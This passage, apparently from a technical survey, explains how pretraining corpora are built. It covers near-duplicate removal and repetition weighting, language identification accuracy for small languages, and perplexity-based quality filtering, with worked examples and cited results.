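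Near-copies also survive ordinary deduplication. Shilov and colleagues searched for them in part of SlimPajama, a corpus from which MinHash had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose passages with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that each had about 4,000 more copies that differed by no more than 14 edits. Removing passages that share a 50-token run would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. These numbers do not describe typical text, because the chosen passages were heavily repeated, but SlimPajama contains over 700,000 passages with at least 1,000 copies. Some of the near-copies came from Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template.

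The experiment continued training existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, and larger models may retain more of a paraphrase's meaning. Still, researchers have begun to change how they measure memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a passage as part of the training data if the data contained a near-copy of it.

### When repetition makes a model worse

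Repetition can also damage a model's performance on new text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small sample that was repeated many times. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the sample was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times. It then predicted new text about as well as a model with less than half as many parameters.

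A larger sample repeated fewer times did less damage, and so did a much smaller one repeated many more times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst samples are small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to use up much of its capacity. The damage peaked at about the point where the model could predict the repeated text almost perfectly, which fits this explanation. The models also lost some of their ability to use text from earlier in their input. In one test, they had to predict a paragraph of *Harry Potter* that appeared 11 times in a row. When repeated text made up only 3% of training, a model could do as badly on this test as one a third of its size, though its overall loss was no worse than that of a model 15% smaller.

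Repeated text can make up more than a tenth of a web corpus even after near-duplicate documents are removed. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted repeated sentences in a corpus already deduplicated with MinHash and found that sentences occurring more than 20 times made up 16.7% of the text. These sentences vary widely in how often they occur, so only some of them would fall in the range that Hernandez and colleagues found most harmful.

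Developers who run short of text also repeat whole corpora on purpose. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that a model continues to learn from repeated tokens, but the harm from overfitting grows faster than the number of repeats. It grows more steeply for larger models and smaller corpora. Removing near-copies first may not change the best number of passes. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on 100 million tokens of C4 did best after 59 passes, with or without extra deduplication. Training on the deduplicated text gave a higher loss, but the models were tested on ordinary C4 pages. Some of those pages have near-copies in the training text, which favours a model that has memorised them.

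### FineWeb's counter-finding

FineWeb's developers gained little from removing as many copies as they could find, although the results above suggest that developers should do this. Their first filters had left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and they ran MinHash over all of them together. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on the resulting text performed only modestly better than one trained on the text before deduplication, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

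The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text because the program compared them with so many others. The developers then trained models on the text it kept and on the text it removed, and the removed text produced the better model. When they read samples, they found that the kept text had more advertisements, lists of unconnected keywords and badly formatted pages.

The FineWeb team ran MinHash on each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a page could appear once in every snapshot that contained it. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb.

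Deduplication can lower the average quality of a corpus. Suppose each of ten snapshots contains 60 useful pages that stay online throughout and 40 junk pages that are new every time. Junk makes up 40% of the collection. Keeping one copy of each page across all ten snapshots leaves 60 useful pages and 400 junk pages, so junk makes up 87%. If the surviving copies of the useful pages are all in the newest snapshot, the nine older ones contain only junk. Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves junk at 40% of the collection.

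FineWeb's result shows that pages with many copies were better on average than pages without them, at least before any strong quality filter. It does not show that models benefit from reading a page many times. *The FineWeb Datasets* suggests that filters aimed directly at poor pages may work better on the leftover text than deduplication does.

*Primus* (2025), which presents a cybersecurity corpus, found the opposite for text that a classifier had already selected. Deduplication reduced 1.21 billion high-scoring tokens from FineWeb to 0.23 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model trained further on the deduplicated text scored clearly higher on cybersecurity questions than the same model trained further on a random 0.23 billion tokens from before deduplication. The classifier had probably removed most of the junk, so deduplication mainly replaced copies with other useful pages.

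Removing repeated passages also seems to be safer than removing whole pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb with exact repeated passages removed scored consistently higher than one trained on ordinary FineWeb. In small tests for *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, MinHash alone did worse than removing repeated passages, and using both was no better than removing passages alone.

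Keeping copies from different snapshots has a drawback too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) tested a multilingual model by giving it the first half of documents from its training text and comparing its output with the second half. The model rarely reproduced the original, but for some English and French pages it repeated boilerplate word for word. The paper traced this to FineWeb, which had not been deduplicated across snapshots.

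### Using the number of copies

If copy counts carry information about quality, a developer can remove the copies but keep the count. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a successor to FineWeb for other languages, calls this "rehydration". Its developers removed near-duplicates across all snapshots in each language, then repeated some of the remaining documents based on how many copies each originally had. Rehydration helped even in languages where deduplication alone brought little or no improvement.

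*K2-V2* (2025) gives the exact repetition weights used to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 12 trillion tokens. Its developers removed duplicates across 99 snapshots and other sources. They then included each web page in the training data 3 times if it had originally had two to five copies, 5 times if it had up to 100, 8 times if it had up to 1,000, and 10 times if it had more. They chose these weights by judgment, guided by some small experiments, and call duplication only an indirect sign of quality.

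The final data mix offers some support for the link between copy count and quality. Pages with more than one copy supply 79% of the web text that a separate quality filter had rated best, and 53% of the rest. The same weights apply to both groups, so the difference comes from the copy counts. But the link appears not to hold for the largest clusters. The developers found that clusters of 1,000 or more documents, which receive the highest weight, usually contained disclaimers, terms and conditions and other templates. This probably does little harm, since these pages make up less than 0.01% of the mix.

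Alrashed and Orabona trained 1.46-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each to test whether pages found in at least two of their merged corpora make better training text than the full deduplicated collection. Models trained on the shared pages scored higher in Arabic (0.161 against 0.153 on a combined score), about the same in Turkish (0.204 against 0.203) and slightly lower in Hindi (0.087 against 0.089).

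Agreement between corpora is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem, because many of them come from Common Crawl and use similar filtering rules. Relying on agreement can also miss good text. Almost 94% of the pages in ArabicWeb24 survived deduplication against the other Arabic corpora, so few of the others contained them, yet ArabicWeb24 was the best single Arabic corpus.

SoftDedup, a 2024 method described by Wang and colleagues, keeps every document but gives less weight in training to those whose content it estimates to be common. This is nearly the reverse of K2-V2's approach, which gives more weight to pages with many copies.

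SemDeDup (2023) looks for texts with similar meanings by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained model computes so that similar meanings get similar numbers (*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). A related method, D4, also selects for variety and made training 20% more efficient. Removing paraphrases may save computation, but Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that it would prevent less memorisation than removing the same number of near-copies.

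### Choosing how many copies of a passage to keep

Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent asked how many copies of each passage a corpus should contain. Their program splits documents at line breaks and sentence endings, replaces numbers with a placeholder and counts identical pieces across the whole corpus. Unlike a suffix array, it misses repeats that begin or end in the middle of a piece, but it does not need to divide the corpus into shards.

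Their rule for how many copies to keep comes from a side effect of sharding. Suppose a program deletes every copy of a passage that occurs more than once in the same shard. A copy then survives only if no other copy has landed in its shard. If C copies are spread at random over N shards, each survives with probability (1 − 1/N)<sup>C−1</sup>, and the expected number of survivors is:

g(C) = C(1 − 1/N)<sup>C−1</sup>

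Most copies of a rare passage survive, while a very common passage almost disappears. Wang and colleagues kept this curve but treated N as an adjustable setting, for which they chose 100/3. They also allow fewer copies of longer passages, because long repeats are more often templates or wholesale copying. For a passage of L characters, the number to keep is 1 + (g(C) − 1)(1 − L/512), rounded up. Passages of 512 characters or more keep one copy. The rule gives these numbers:

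| Copies in the corpus | Kept at 128 characters | Kept at 256 characters | Kept at 512 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A short passage gains from extra copies up to about 33 and loses from any beyond that. The program may keep more copies than these numbers because it deletes only runs of at least 100 characters, to avoid leaving documents full of small gaps.

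To test the rule, the team trained 30-billion-parameter models on 294.9 billion tokens each. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb that a classifier had selected as educational. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays on shards | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
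| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |
| The new rule without MinHash | not given | 52.92 |

The new rule's lead over suffix arrays, 0.11 or 0.13 points, is too small to mean much, because the two versions of the rule differ by 2.7 points on one mathematics benchmark. Its lead over keeping one copy of each passage is larger, about 0.8 points, and that comparison is cleaner because both methods find the same repeats. The model trained on one copy of each passage also scored lowest of the six on both tests of factual knowledge. This fits Lee and colleagues' warning that a model needs to memorise some things, although two benchmarks are weak evidence.

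MinHash removed 84% of the corpus and slightly lowered the average score. Each model read only about 5% as many tokens as the full corpus contains, so even a page with ten copies would have appeared less than once on average. The comparison therefore mostly measures the effect of which pages a model reads, not the harm of reading the same page twice. Boilerplate with thousands of copies does repeat at this scale, which may explain why removing passages helped but removing whole pages did not.

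On a second corpus, of web pages containing code, the new rule raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 without deduplication to 41.40. The team tested no other deduplication method on that corpus, so it is unclear whether a simpler one would have done as well.

### Popularity as a measure of worth

These papers measure how deduplication affects benchmark scores, efficiency and memorisation. Deduplication rules also determine how much influence a text gains by being widely copied, though this is an inference from how the rules work, not a finding of the papers.

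Suppose 300 newspapers reprint a news agency's report, and one blog post disputes it. The report outweighs the post 300 to 1 in the raw crawl and 8 to 1 with K2-V2's weights. If a developer keeps one copy of everything, the report and the post each count once. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the report's longer paragraphs count once, like the post.

Keeping one copy of each text gives a widely reprinted view the same weight as a rare one. Repeating pages according to their copy count makes popularity a measure of worth, but text is copied for several reasons. Editors may have chosen a report because it was good, or because their newspaper had a contract with the agency. A page may have 90 copies because its owner kept the same server running through 90 snapshots. Lee and colleagues note that licences and automatic messages repeat for legal or economic reasons, which have little to do with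 whether anyone values the text.

Deduplication also treats copying differently from agreement. If 300 people make the same argument in their own words, MinHash deduplication keeps all their posts because they share few shingles, but if they all paste the same statement, it keeps only one. An organised campaign that distributes a fixed text therefore loses most of its weight in the training data, unless its supporters rewrite the text. Removing texts with similar meanings could catch the rewritten versions, but it could also reduce hundreds of independently formed opinions to a single document.

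## Identifying the language of a page

Deduplication works in any language because it only compares strings of characters, but many later filters work in just one. A list of Turkish obscenities or a model that scores text against Polish Wikipedia is useless on a page in Swahili, so a pipeline has to sort pages by language first. A developer who wants only English needs the same step to discard everything else. Language identification works well for the largest languages on the web and badly for many small ones, though it has had a reputation as a solved problem for about twenty years.

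### How fastText labels a text

The standard tool is fastText, a program from Facebook that sorts texts into categories. Its ready-made language identifier, lid.176, covers 176 languages. CCNet uses it, and Wenzek and colleagues report that it processes about 1,000 documents a second on one processor core. Its training text came from Wikipedia, the example sentences on the Tatoeba website and a news site called SETimes. In *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) describe a fastText model with much wider coverage, 1,665 languages. Both work in roughly the same way:

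1. The program cuts the text into character n-grams, which are runs of a few neighbouring characters. In runs of two and three, "page" gives "pa", "ag", "ge", "pag" and "age". GlotLID uses runs of two to five.
2. It looks up a vector for each n-gram, a list of numbers that it learned in training. GlotLID's vectors have 256 numbers.
3. It averages these vectors into a single vector for the whole text.
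4. For each language, it multiplies the numbers in the average by that language's weights and adds up the products. The sum is the language's raw score, s.
5. It converts the raw scores into confidence values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A language's confidence is e<sup>s</sup> divided by the total of e<sup>s</sup> over all languages.
6. It returns the language with the highest confidence if that reaches the threshold. Otherwise the text gets no label, and most pipelines discard it.

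Suppose a sentence has raw scores of 3 for Spanish, 1 for Portuguese and 0 for Italian, and these are the only languages. The values of e<sup>s</sup> are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in Spanish is 20.1/23.8, or 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the sentence and a threshold of 0.9 discards it.

Steps 3 and 4 only average and add, so a language's raw score is the average of what each n-gram contributes by itself. This makes the method fast and lets a developer see which n-grams produced a label, but a few repeated n-grams can outweigh the rest of the text. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) at Google ran a small neural network, which used the same kind of n-grams, over a large crawl. Half of the sentences it labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, were English and contained the word "essay" at least three times. "Essa" is the fifth most common four-letter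 sequence in Oromo.

### Choosing a threshold

CCNet uses a confidence threshold of 0.5, RefinedWeb uses 0.65, and C4 uses 0.99 with a different tool, langdetect. We can't tell from these thresholds which corpus was filtered most strictly, because each tool produces its own range of confidence values. Franc, for example, usually gives its first choice a value of 1.0 and several other languages nearly as much, so even a threshold of 0.99 would remove almost nothing. Kargaran and colleagues rejected Franc partly because of these scores.

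Separate labels for varieties of the same language can also cause a page to be rejected. An identifier that has labels for several kinds of Arabic might score a page 0.4 for Standard Arabic, 0.3 for Najdi and 0.2 for Egyptian. The page is very probably Arabic, but no single score reaches a threshold of 0.5. Kargaran and colleagues suggest adding the varieties' scores in such cases, which here gives 0.9.

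They also measured the effect of a threshold, using sentences from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The results below are averages over the 124 languages that both tools cover, but the test also included other languages, as the web does. Precision (P) is the share of a tool's labels for a language that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of texts in that language that the tool labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. The false-positive rate is the share of texts in other languages that the tool wrongly labels as that language.

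| Threshold | F1, lid.176 | False positives, lid.176 | F1, GlotLID | False positives, GlotLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 0.79% | 86.8% | 0.30% |
| 0.3 | 64.4% | 0.25% | 87.9% | 0.26% |
| 0.5 | 64.7% | 0.14% | 89.0% | 0.21% |

Raising the threshold to as much as 0.5 helped both tools here, mainly by rejecting text in languages they did not cover. But a stricter threshold can also discard good text. On FLORES-200, a test made from professional translations of Wikimedia articles, a threshold of 0.5 cut GlotLID's false positives to about a third but lowered its F1 from 95.7% to 92.4%. Kargaran and colleagues did not use a threshold of 0.7 with the fastText models, because so few texts reached it that F1 was low.

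A threshold that suits one language can be too strict or too loose for another. FineWeb2 sets a separate threshold for each language, and its threshold for Portuguese is 0.799. *Fine PT-PT Web* uses this value with GlotLID to build a European Portuguese corpus, and also removes pages from Brazilian addresses. Two classifiers that distinguish European from Brazilian Portuguese still labelled 13.6% and 17.1% of the finished corpus as Brazilian. Even a fairly high threshold does little to separate two varieties that share most of their n-grams.

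### Why small languages get the most noise

A language identifier with a very low error rate can still produce a corpus that is mostly in the wrong language. Suppose 10,000 pages out of a billion are in a particular language. If the identifier finds 95% of them and wrongly gives the same label to 1 in 10,000 of the other pages, the corpus will contain about 9,500 pages in that language and 100,000 in others.

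- The language has 10,000 pages, and the tool finds 9,500 of them.
- There are 999,990,000 other pages, and the tool mislabels 99,999 of them.
- It returns 109,499 pages in total, of which 9,500, or about 9%, are in the right language.

If x is the language's share of the web, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the precision is:

xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

With the same tool, precision depends heavily on how common the language is:

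| Share of all pages | Returned pages in the right language |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

Getting 90% precision for the language in the example would require a false-positive rate of about one in 950,000. FLORES-200 has about 1,000 test sentences for each of some 200 languages, far too few to measure such a rate. Most tests also contain similar amounts of each language, which hides the problem. Kargaran and colleagues made the sizes more realistic by counting the sentences of some large languages 100 times. GlotLID's precision for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, had been 91%. With Tibetan sentences counted 100 times, GlotLID labeled 10,300 of them as Dzongkha, and its precision fell to 9%.

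Caswell and colleagues trained language identifiers on up to 1,629 languages and crawled about 100 billion web documents. The identifiers had median F1 scores of around 97% on clean test sentences, but did much worse on the crawled text. People who spoke the language, or a closely related one, judged samples in 17 languages, and in the median language only 5.5% of the sentences were correctly labeled. The figure was 2% for Swiss German and 98.8% for Divehi, the language of the Maldives, which was helped by a script that no other language uses.

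They then tried three ways to clean up the results. The first kept a sentence if at least 20% of its words were in a list of known words for the language. The second required at least one word that is common in the language but rare on the web as a whole, such as "wetin" in Nigerian Pidgin. The third used a transformer, a larger neural network that had also trained on the noisy crawl. Median precision rose to 52.5% with the first method, 47.5% with the second and 71.2% with the third. No method was best for every language. The word lists raised precision for Oromo from 5% to about 80%, while the transformer reached only 33%. But the transformer raised precision for Bhojpuri, a relative of Hindi, from 4% to 83%, while the word lists did not help. The team used only clean sentences to measure how much good text each method lost, so the losses on real web pages may be larger.

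### What an audit found in published corpora

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers check up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five public collections. None of the sampled sentences were correct in 15 corpora, and fewer than half were correct in 87. Three of the collections pair sentences with their translations, and many of their errors were bad translations. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, consist of ordinary web text for training language models. OSCAR's developers used fastText to label the language of each line, while mC4's used CLD3, a small neural network from Google, to label whole pages.

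| | OSCAR | mC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Corpora checked | 51 | 48 |
| Correct sentences, average per corpus | 87% | 72% |
| Sentences in the wrong language | 6% | 16% |
| Sentences that are not language at all | 7% | 11% |
| Correct sentences, weighted by corpus size | 99% | 93% |
| Corpora with no correct sentence | 7 | 0 |
| Corpora with fewer than half correct | 11 | 9 |

The weighted figures help explain why nobody had reported the problem. English supplied 43% of OSCAR's sentences and 36% of mC4's, so a random sample from either collection looks clean. Much of the text labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of the text labeled as Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana.

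The volunteers deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the counts do not describe a typical corpus. Caswell and colleagues checked the thirty smallest corpora in OSCAR and found no correct sentences in six, two of which contained only one sentence. Some volunteers did not speak the language they checked and relied on dictionaries and web searches, but their labels matched those of proficient speakers 98% of the time on a sample of OSCAR corpora.

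Filtering a noisy corpus with a better language identifier can improve its precision but also remove much of the correct text. Kreutzer and colleagues tried this on the noisiest corpora in CCAligned, one of the translation collections. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. The Lingala corpus went from 8% correct to 80%, and shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

### Where the errors come from

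Many mislabelled pages are in a close relative of the target language. A formal sentence in Nigerian Pidgin can be identical to English, so no identifier could tell the two apart from the text alone. Other errors occur because the tool has no label for a page's real language or script. Caswell and colleagues' identifier covered Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in the Cyrillic alphabet. It labelled text in these languages as Uyghur when it was written in Arabic script, and this mislabelled text made up most of the Uyghur corpus.

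People sometimes disagree on the label too. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than eighty annotators, mostly language researchers, to label lines from web pages in languages they spoke. Of the 2,043 lines that received exactly two different labels, 1,218 had two labels that were both kinds of Arabic. Many Arabic speakers move between Standard Arabic and a local variety, even within a sentence. The problem is milder in English, where identifiers do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties than on edited prose.

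A page in several languages can be labelled line by line, which breaks up the document, or as a whole, which can erase a minority language. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, switched OSCAR from lines to documents. Their program still labels each line first and accepts a label only if its confidence is above 0.8. It then takes the language with the most text, multiplies the confidence of each line in that language by the line's share of the page, and discards the page if the products add up to less than 0.6. Pages with a balanced mixture of languages go into a separate multilingual corpus. If a page has two languages, each must supply at least a third of the text.

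Some mixed pages fail both tests. Suppose 68% of a page is Swahili, with a confidence of 0.85 on every line, and the rest is English. The page does not count as multilingual because English makes up only 32% of it, just under the required third. The total for Swahili is 0.68 × 0.85, or 0.58, which is too low to keep the page, so the program discards it.

After the switch, OSCAR's corpus of Alemannic German, which is spoken in and around Switzerland, shrank from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes. Pages with a few Alemannic lines among German ones now counted as German. The German corpus contained about 30 megabytes of lines labelled Alemannic, though some may have been ordinary German that fastText had mislabelled.

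Names, lists and short lines are easy to mislabel because they contain few of the n-grams that mark a language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that GlotLID labelled a list of football clubs as Banjar (a language of Borneo), a Spanish listing for a Peugeot pepper mill as Finnish, and a Chinese citation as Hebrew. Such errors do little harm to English, Spanish or Chinese, which have plenty of other text, but by the base-rate calculation they can outnumber the genuine text in a small language. Damaged text has the same effect. In Caswell and colleagues' crawl, about 91% of the text labelled as Varhadi, a language of western India, came from PDF files with garbled characters.

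Training text explains many of the remaining failures. For many small languages, the only labelled text available is a Bible translation or other religious writing. An identifier trained on it may learn the vocabulary of scripture as much as the language. According to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, FineWeb2's developers found that GlotLID tends to pick out religious text when it sorts web pages. GlotLID did well on Tetum, a language of East Timor, when the test sentences came from the same sources as its training text, but it labelled no sentences in the human rights declaration as Tetum. Wikipedia has a different weakness, since in some languages much of it consists of templated articles, such as census entries.

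### Newer identifiers on real web text

CommonLID tests language identifiers on the kind of text they sort in a pipeline. It contains 373,230 lines in 109 languages, mostly from Common Crawl. The table compares F1 on these lines with F1 on FLORES+, an expanded version of FLORES-200. The first two score columns count only the languages a tool covers. The last column counts all 109 and gives a tool zero for each language it doesn't cover.

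| Identifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID, covered languages | CommonLID, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5% | 68.6% (96 languages) | 60.4% |
| CLD2 | 87.8% | 79.3% (68) | 49.5% |
| NLLB's fastText model | 92.2% | 72.6% (74) | 49.3% |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4% | 68.0% (76) | 47.4% |
| CLD3 | 71.5% | 66.2% (55) | 34.3% |

GlotLID scores 28 points lower on web lines than on clean sentences. OpenLID-v2, a fastText model for 193 languages, has a similar drop even though its developers audited its training data. CLD2, which Google released in 2013 and trained on web pages, scores highest on the languages it covers, but it omits many small ones.

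The scores in the middle column are averages over different sets of languages, so they do not give a fair ranking. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also pooled CommonLID with five other tests and compared the tools on 76 shared languages. GlotLID scored highest, at 91.6%, followed by CLD2 at 84.7%. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-5, a general language model from 2025, nearly matched GlotLID on these languages (91.8% against 93.5%). But on African languages GPT-5 scored 66.6% against GlotLID's 90.6%, and it needs far more computation per page.

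CommonLID may be too harsh on lines with a broad label such as "Arabic", where a tool that outputs "Standard Arabic" can lose points for a reasonable answer. It is also too lenient, because the researchers used existing identifiers and an existing corpus to find pages for the annotators, so the test leaves out text that all of these had missed.

A Somali test from May 2026 shows how much the choice of tool can matter for one language. The developer of *SomaliWeb v1* collected 200 texts, 40 each in Somali, English, Arabic, French and Swahili, and ran three identifiers on them:

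| Identifier | F1 on Somali | 95% confidence interval | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| lid.176 | 14% | 0% to 29% | 178,823 |
| GlotLID | 83% | 71% to 92% | 3,945 |
| langdetect | 88% | 80% to 95% | 417 |

The lid.176 model labeled only 3 of the 40 Somali texts correctly. The test is small and had a single annotator, so it cannot show whether GlotLID or langdetect is better, but the gap between lid.176 and the other two is too large to be chance. The result is also consistent with Caswell and colleagues' finding that the Somali corpus in OSCAR, which relied on fastText, had 42 sentences, none of them in Somali. SomaliWeb, built from later and larger collections, has 819,322 documents in Somali, which has about 25 million speakers.

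Speed is one reason to keep using lid.176. If web pages were as short as the test texts, the laptop in this experiment would need about three and a half hours to label 2.2 billion pages with lid.176, six and a half days with GlotLID and two months with langdetect. A developer who wants mainly English loses little by choosing the fastest tool.

GlotLID mislabelled 11 of the 40 Somali texts as other African languages written in Latin script, including Fulfulde, Wolof and Bambara. In a real pipeline, such errors move pages from the Somali corpus into corpora that may be even smaller.

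## Scoring text by perplexity against a reference corpus

A page that passes language identification can still be useless. A list of search keywords may consist entirely of English words, and a badly garbled scan of Polish text may still be identified as Polish. CCNet's last step therefore compares each page with a reference corpus, which is text that developers take as the standard of quality. CCNet trains a small language model on its reference corpus, Wikipedia, and uses the model to score each web page by perplexity, which is lower the more closely the page resembles the reference text.

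### Computing perplexity

Perplexity combines the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text. For a text of N tokens, it is:

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05.

- The natural logarithms are −1.61, −2.30, −0.69 and −3.00, which add up to −7.60.
- Their average is −1.90.
- The perplexity is exp(1.90), or about 6.7.

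A perplexity of 6.7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 6.7 equally likely tokens. If the model assigned each token in the text a probability ten times smaller, the perplexity would be ten times higher, about 67.

The formula averages over tokens, so a page does not score worse just for being long. But scores for short texts are erratic. If the fourth token were a garbled character with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity of the four-token text would jump from 6.7 to 100. In a page of 1,000 tokens, the same change would raise perplexity by about 1%.

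The score also depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. If it split the same text into eight tokens and the model gave the text the same total probability, the perplexity would be 2.6. Perplexities are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model and tokenizer.

### A 5-gram model of Wikipedia

CCNet's scorer is a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from only the four tokens before it. Training consists of counting every run of one to five tokens in Wikipedia. If "is the capital of" occurs 1,000 times and "France" follows it 40 times, the simplest estimate of the probability that "France" comes next is 0.04.

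Simple counting fails on runs that never occur in Wikipedia. Their probability would be zero, and a single one would make the perplexity of a whole page infinite. Kneser-Ney smoothing avoids this by subtracting a small discount, d, from every count and using the freed probability for predictions from a shorter run:

p(w | c) = max(count(c w) − d, 0) / count(c) + λ(c) p(w | c′)

Here w is the token, c is the run before it, and c′ is the same run without its first token. λ(c) is the share of probability that the discounts free up. If 300 different tokens follow "is the capital of" and the discount is 0.75, this share is 0.75 × 300/1,000, or 0.225. The probability of "France" is then 39.25/1,000 plus 0.225 times its probability after "the capital of". For a token that never follows the full run, the first term is zero. If the token never follows the shorter run either, the model drops another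 token from the run, and so on down to single tokens.

For these shorter runs, the method counts how many different tokens come before a run instead of how often the run occurs. "Francisco" is common in Wikipedia but nearly always follows "San", so it gets a low probability anywhere else.

A 5-gram model like this predicts each token from only the four before it. It gives "France" the same probability in "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", because the city's name is five tokens back. Developers use it because it is fast. Scoring a page only requires looking up stored counts, not running a neural network. The usual program, KenLM, keeps the counts in a hash table or a more compact tree, as *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) explains. In CCNet, the 5-gram model took only 13% of the processor time in the stage that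 removed duplicates, labelled languages and scored pages, while splitting the text into tokens took 33%.

Neural scorers need much more compute. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed 56 GPU-hours to score about 6 billion tokens with a network of 137 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At that rate, the English text in CCNet would take almost 5,000 GPU-hours.

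### Head, middle and tail

Wenzek and colleagues trained a separate tokeniser and 5-gram model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. They then used perplexity to divide each language's pages into three equal parts called head, middle and tail, with the most Wikipedia-like pages in the head.

Each language needed its own thresholds because the distribution of scores varied widely between languages. Wenzek and colleagues suspect that the variation reflects the size of each Wikipedia more than the quality of the web pages. Their English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as their Gujarati one. Splitting each language's pages into equal thirds avoids comparing scores across languages, but it also puts a third of the pages in the head regardless of their quality.

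To test the split, they trained word vectors on each part. A standard test uses these vectors to complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to ...". The percentages of correct answers were:

| Part of the corpus | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.9 | 65.3 |
| Middle | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Tail | 62.0 | 59.9 |

The large drop in the English tail suggests the score finds worse text. But many of the usual English analogy questions are about topics such as capitals and currencies, which favours text that resembles an encyclopedia. Word vectors are also much simpler than a language model.

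The team trained BERT, an early language model, on the head and, separately, on Wikipedia, in four languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the models trained on web text averaged 75.9%, against 72.6% for those trained on Wikipedia. The gain was largest in Urdu, at 7 points, because the Urdu Wikipedia is so small. These results are good evidence for using web text but weaker evidence for the perplexity score, since the team did not train BERT on the middle or the tail.

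Wenzek and colleagues kept the tail because they thought some of it would be useful for specific applications. Others have used perplexity to delete text. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions two earlier projects, including the multilingual corpus ROOTS, that removed text as unnatural language if its perplexity was high when measured against Wikipedia.

### Both ends of the scale

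Lists of keywords get a high perplexity because their words rarely follow one another in ordinary sentences. But Wenzek and colleagues also found valid text in the tail, such as blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums full of jargon. These words and phrases are rare in Wikipedia, so the model assigns them a low probability. Text in dialect also gets a high perplexity, as does poetry, which often uses unexpected words deliberately. The score measures how much a page differs from Wikipedia, which may be because the page is bad or because it is a different kind of writing. A later section discusses whose writing this affects.

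Very low perplexity can also signal a problem, because a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia gives an excellent score to any page built from the stock sentences of Wikipedia's templated articles.

Repetition affects neural models even more, because they can use much earlier text. Suppose a page repeats one phrase 50 times. A neural model might have a perplexity of 100 on the first copy and 1.1 on each of the others, which it can predict from the earlier copies. The perplexity of the whole page would then be 1.2, lower than that of any good article. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four tokens, so it would score every copy at about 100. It gives such a page a low perplexity only if the repeated phrase is common in its reference corpus.

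*Fine PT-PT Web* reports measurements of this effect in bits per byte, which is the total surprise of a text divided by its length in bytes. This allows comparison between models that use different tokens. The four-token text above has a total surprise of 11 bits, the negative sum of the base-2 logarithms of its token probabilities. If the text is 16 bytes long, that is 0.69 bits per byte, regardless of how many tokens a model splits it into.

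The team used four neural models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to score 10,000 Portuguese documents removed by each rule-based filter and 10,000 random ones that had passed them all. Documents removed by the general quality rules were harder to predict than those that passed, while documents removed for repetition were the easiest of all. All four models ranked the groups in this order, even one trained only on English. The samples exaggerate the differences because the team chose the worst documents that each filter had caught.

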